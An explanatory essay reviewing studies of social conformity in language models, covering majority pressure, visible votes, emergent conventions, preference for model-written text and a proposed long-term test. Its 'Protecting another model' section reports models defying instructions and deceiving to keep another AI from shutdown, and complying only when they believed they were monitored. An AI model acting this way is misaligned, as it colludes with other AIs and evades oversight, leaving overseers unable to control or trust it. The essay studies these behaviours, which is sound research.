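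Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared pressure from AIs with pressure from people. They gave 12 models questions that each model had already answered correctly alone, but this time they showed it seven invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. In some trials, they described the model as an AI assistant and labelled the participants as AI assistants "like you" or as humans. In other trials, they assigned the model and the participants to meaningless blue or green groups.

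| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| Participants in the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Participants in the other colour group | 4.2% |

Models followed AI majorities significantly more than unlabelled ones, while labelling a majority as human made no significant difference. The gap between AI and human majorities was 5.6 percentage points, but the gap between the two colours was 12.2 points. Much of the models' apparent tendency to follow AIs could therefore be a response to any label that puts them in the same group as the others. When the researchers asked models to reason before answering, conformity to unlabelled participants fell to 6.7%, and the AI and human labels no longer had a significant effect.

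Treating agreement as evidence doesn't fully explain these results, since a colour doesn't indicate who is right. Imitation of human text is a more plausible explanation. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had learned only to predict text favoured their own group. Soffer and colleagues add that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for pleasing a peer, but they warn that training AIs to work together could strengthen the bias.

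The people in this experiment were fellow participants, not the model's users or makers. An experiment on auditing comes closer to comparing a superior with a peer. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), unsupported pressure from a superior changed the judgements of GPT-6 and Claude models in all 12 settings, and pressure from a peer did so in 11. But the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus yielded to the superior only when pushed towards a more cautious estimate. If they had simply wanted the superior's approval, they should have yielded in either direction. The experiment also compares roles in an audit, not AIs with people.

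### Votes that others will see

A better test of approval is to change who will see the answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were at a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other participants preferred the other. In one version the ballot was anonymous, and in another everyone would see each member's vote. They ran each condition 120 times.

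Four of the six models conformed more when others would see their vote. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to visibility alone, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to either condition.

Neither fruit was correct, and the other participants' opinions were the same in both versions, so the difference is hard to explain as the model treating agreement as evidence. Role-play explains it more easily, because people often vote with the group when their colleagues are watching, and a model that has learned from accounts of such meetings could predict this without wanting anyone's approval. The prompt also described the others as people, so the experiment doesn't show that models care how other AIs judge them.

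### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of models can also settle on a shared habit without being told to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested groups of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last five interactions, but the prompt never mentioned a wider group.

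With every model except Llama 2, the oldest, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. A simple mathematical model, in which agents remember words and reuse those that worked, produced a similar pattern.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time. Those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this favoured M across the group.

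The researchers then added copies that always used the rival letter. These copies had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may be repeating what they have read about such games. When shown the rules, most of the 14 models they tested identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked all treated the game as one against a single partner. If each pair had stuck to its first success, the group would have remained divided. A memorized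 script also wouldn't explain how a minority could overturn a convention.

The reply is convincing about how the groups reached agreement, but neither explanation involves regard for peers, because the game rewarded the models for matching. The models are more like the children in Hawaii who needed a common language than like a teenager who wants to be admired.

### A taste for text written by models

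Models also tend to choose things that other models have described. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films. In each pair, a person had written one description and a model the other, and the prompt didn't identify which was which. For comparison, 13 research assistants did a similar task, with six people judging each kind of item. The table shows how often models and people chose the item that a model had described.

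| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The difference for products is too large to dismiss, even with so few people, though all five models are now old. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever text comes first, which can hide a preference. A model that took the first item 80% of the time, and otherwise chose the model-written text 90% of the time, would choose that text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

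Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models especially liked their own writing. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so any favouritism is small. Žatuchin also cites research in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever wrote it. Familiar style could therefore explain the preference, without models recognizing the writer as a fellow AI or caring about its opinion.

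### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports how eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, responded when their instructions threatened another AI. Researchers told each model about its past dealings with the other AI but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight sometimes tried to keep the other AI running by acting against their instructions, and some of these actions involved deception. They did so even for AIs that had been uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%.

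A separate team repeated part of the study with 50 trials per condition and described the results in *Peer preservation in LLMs*. In most scenarios, the models again protected the other AI more when their relations with it were better. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) suggests two simpler explanations. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or they may treat deleting another AI as a kind of harm because they were trained to avoid causing harm. A story about a helpful partner facing shutdown could also lead models to role-play. Researchers could test some of these explanations by swapping the other AI for a person's irreplaceable work. If models protected that work just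 as often, they would have no special regard for AIs.

Protecting another AI also doesn't imply wanting its approval. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models sometimes followed their instructions when they believed people were monitoring them, but protected the other AI when they didn't. In these cases, people's judgement still affected what the models did, if only as something to avoid.

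### A test that follows one system

None of these experiments shows whether a system's response to its makers and peers changes as it gains experience. Soffer and colleagues started afresh with every question, and the copies in the letter game remembered only five interactions. Longer contact may matter. Soffer and colleagues describe an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and showed strong pressure to conform to the group's norms. But there was no comparison group, and the agents may have used the language of loyalty without feeling loyal.

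To look for a shift, researchers could start with identical copies of a system that keeps learning, or at least has a long memory. They would assign some copies at random to work mostly with other AIs and the rest to work mostly with people. Every few weeks, each copy would make choices that have no right answer, knowing that its makers favour one option and its AI colleagues the other. Sometimes only the makers would see the choice, sometimes only the other AIs, and sometimes nobody. For each audience, the researchers would calculate

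sway = share choosing the audience's option when it will see − the same share in private

Suppose a copy of an AI system chooses each of two options half the time in private. At first, it chooses its makers' preferred option 80% of the time when its makers will see the choice, and its peers' preferred option 55% of the time when its peers will see it. Its makers' influence is therefore 30 percentage points and its peers' is 5. If these figures were 10 and 25 six months later, the stronger influence would have shifted from its makers to its peers. If they were 30 and 25, its peers would have gained influence without its makers losing any. A comparison with copies that worked mostly with people would show whether contact with other AIs had caused the change.

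The researchers would also have to vary whether each audience could reward or punish the system, since a system may defer to its makers only because they can retrain it. The test would be easier than research on adolescents in one respect, because nobody can raise the same child twice with different friends. But the private condition works only if the system believes that nobody is watching, and an AI that has read about such experiments may doubt this, as a Soviet schoolchild might have.
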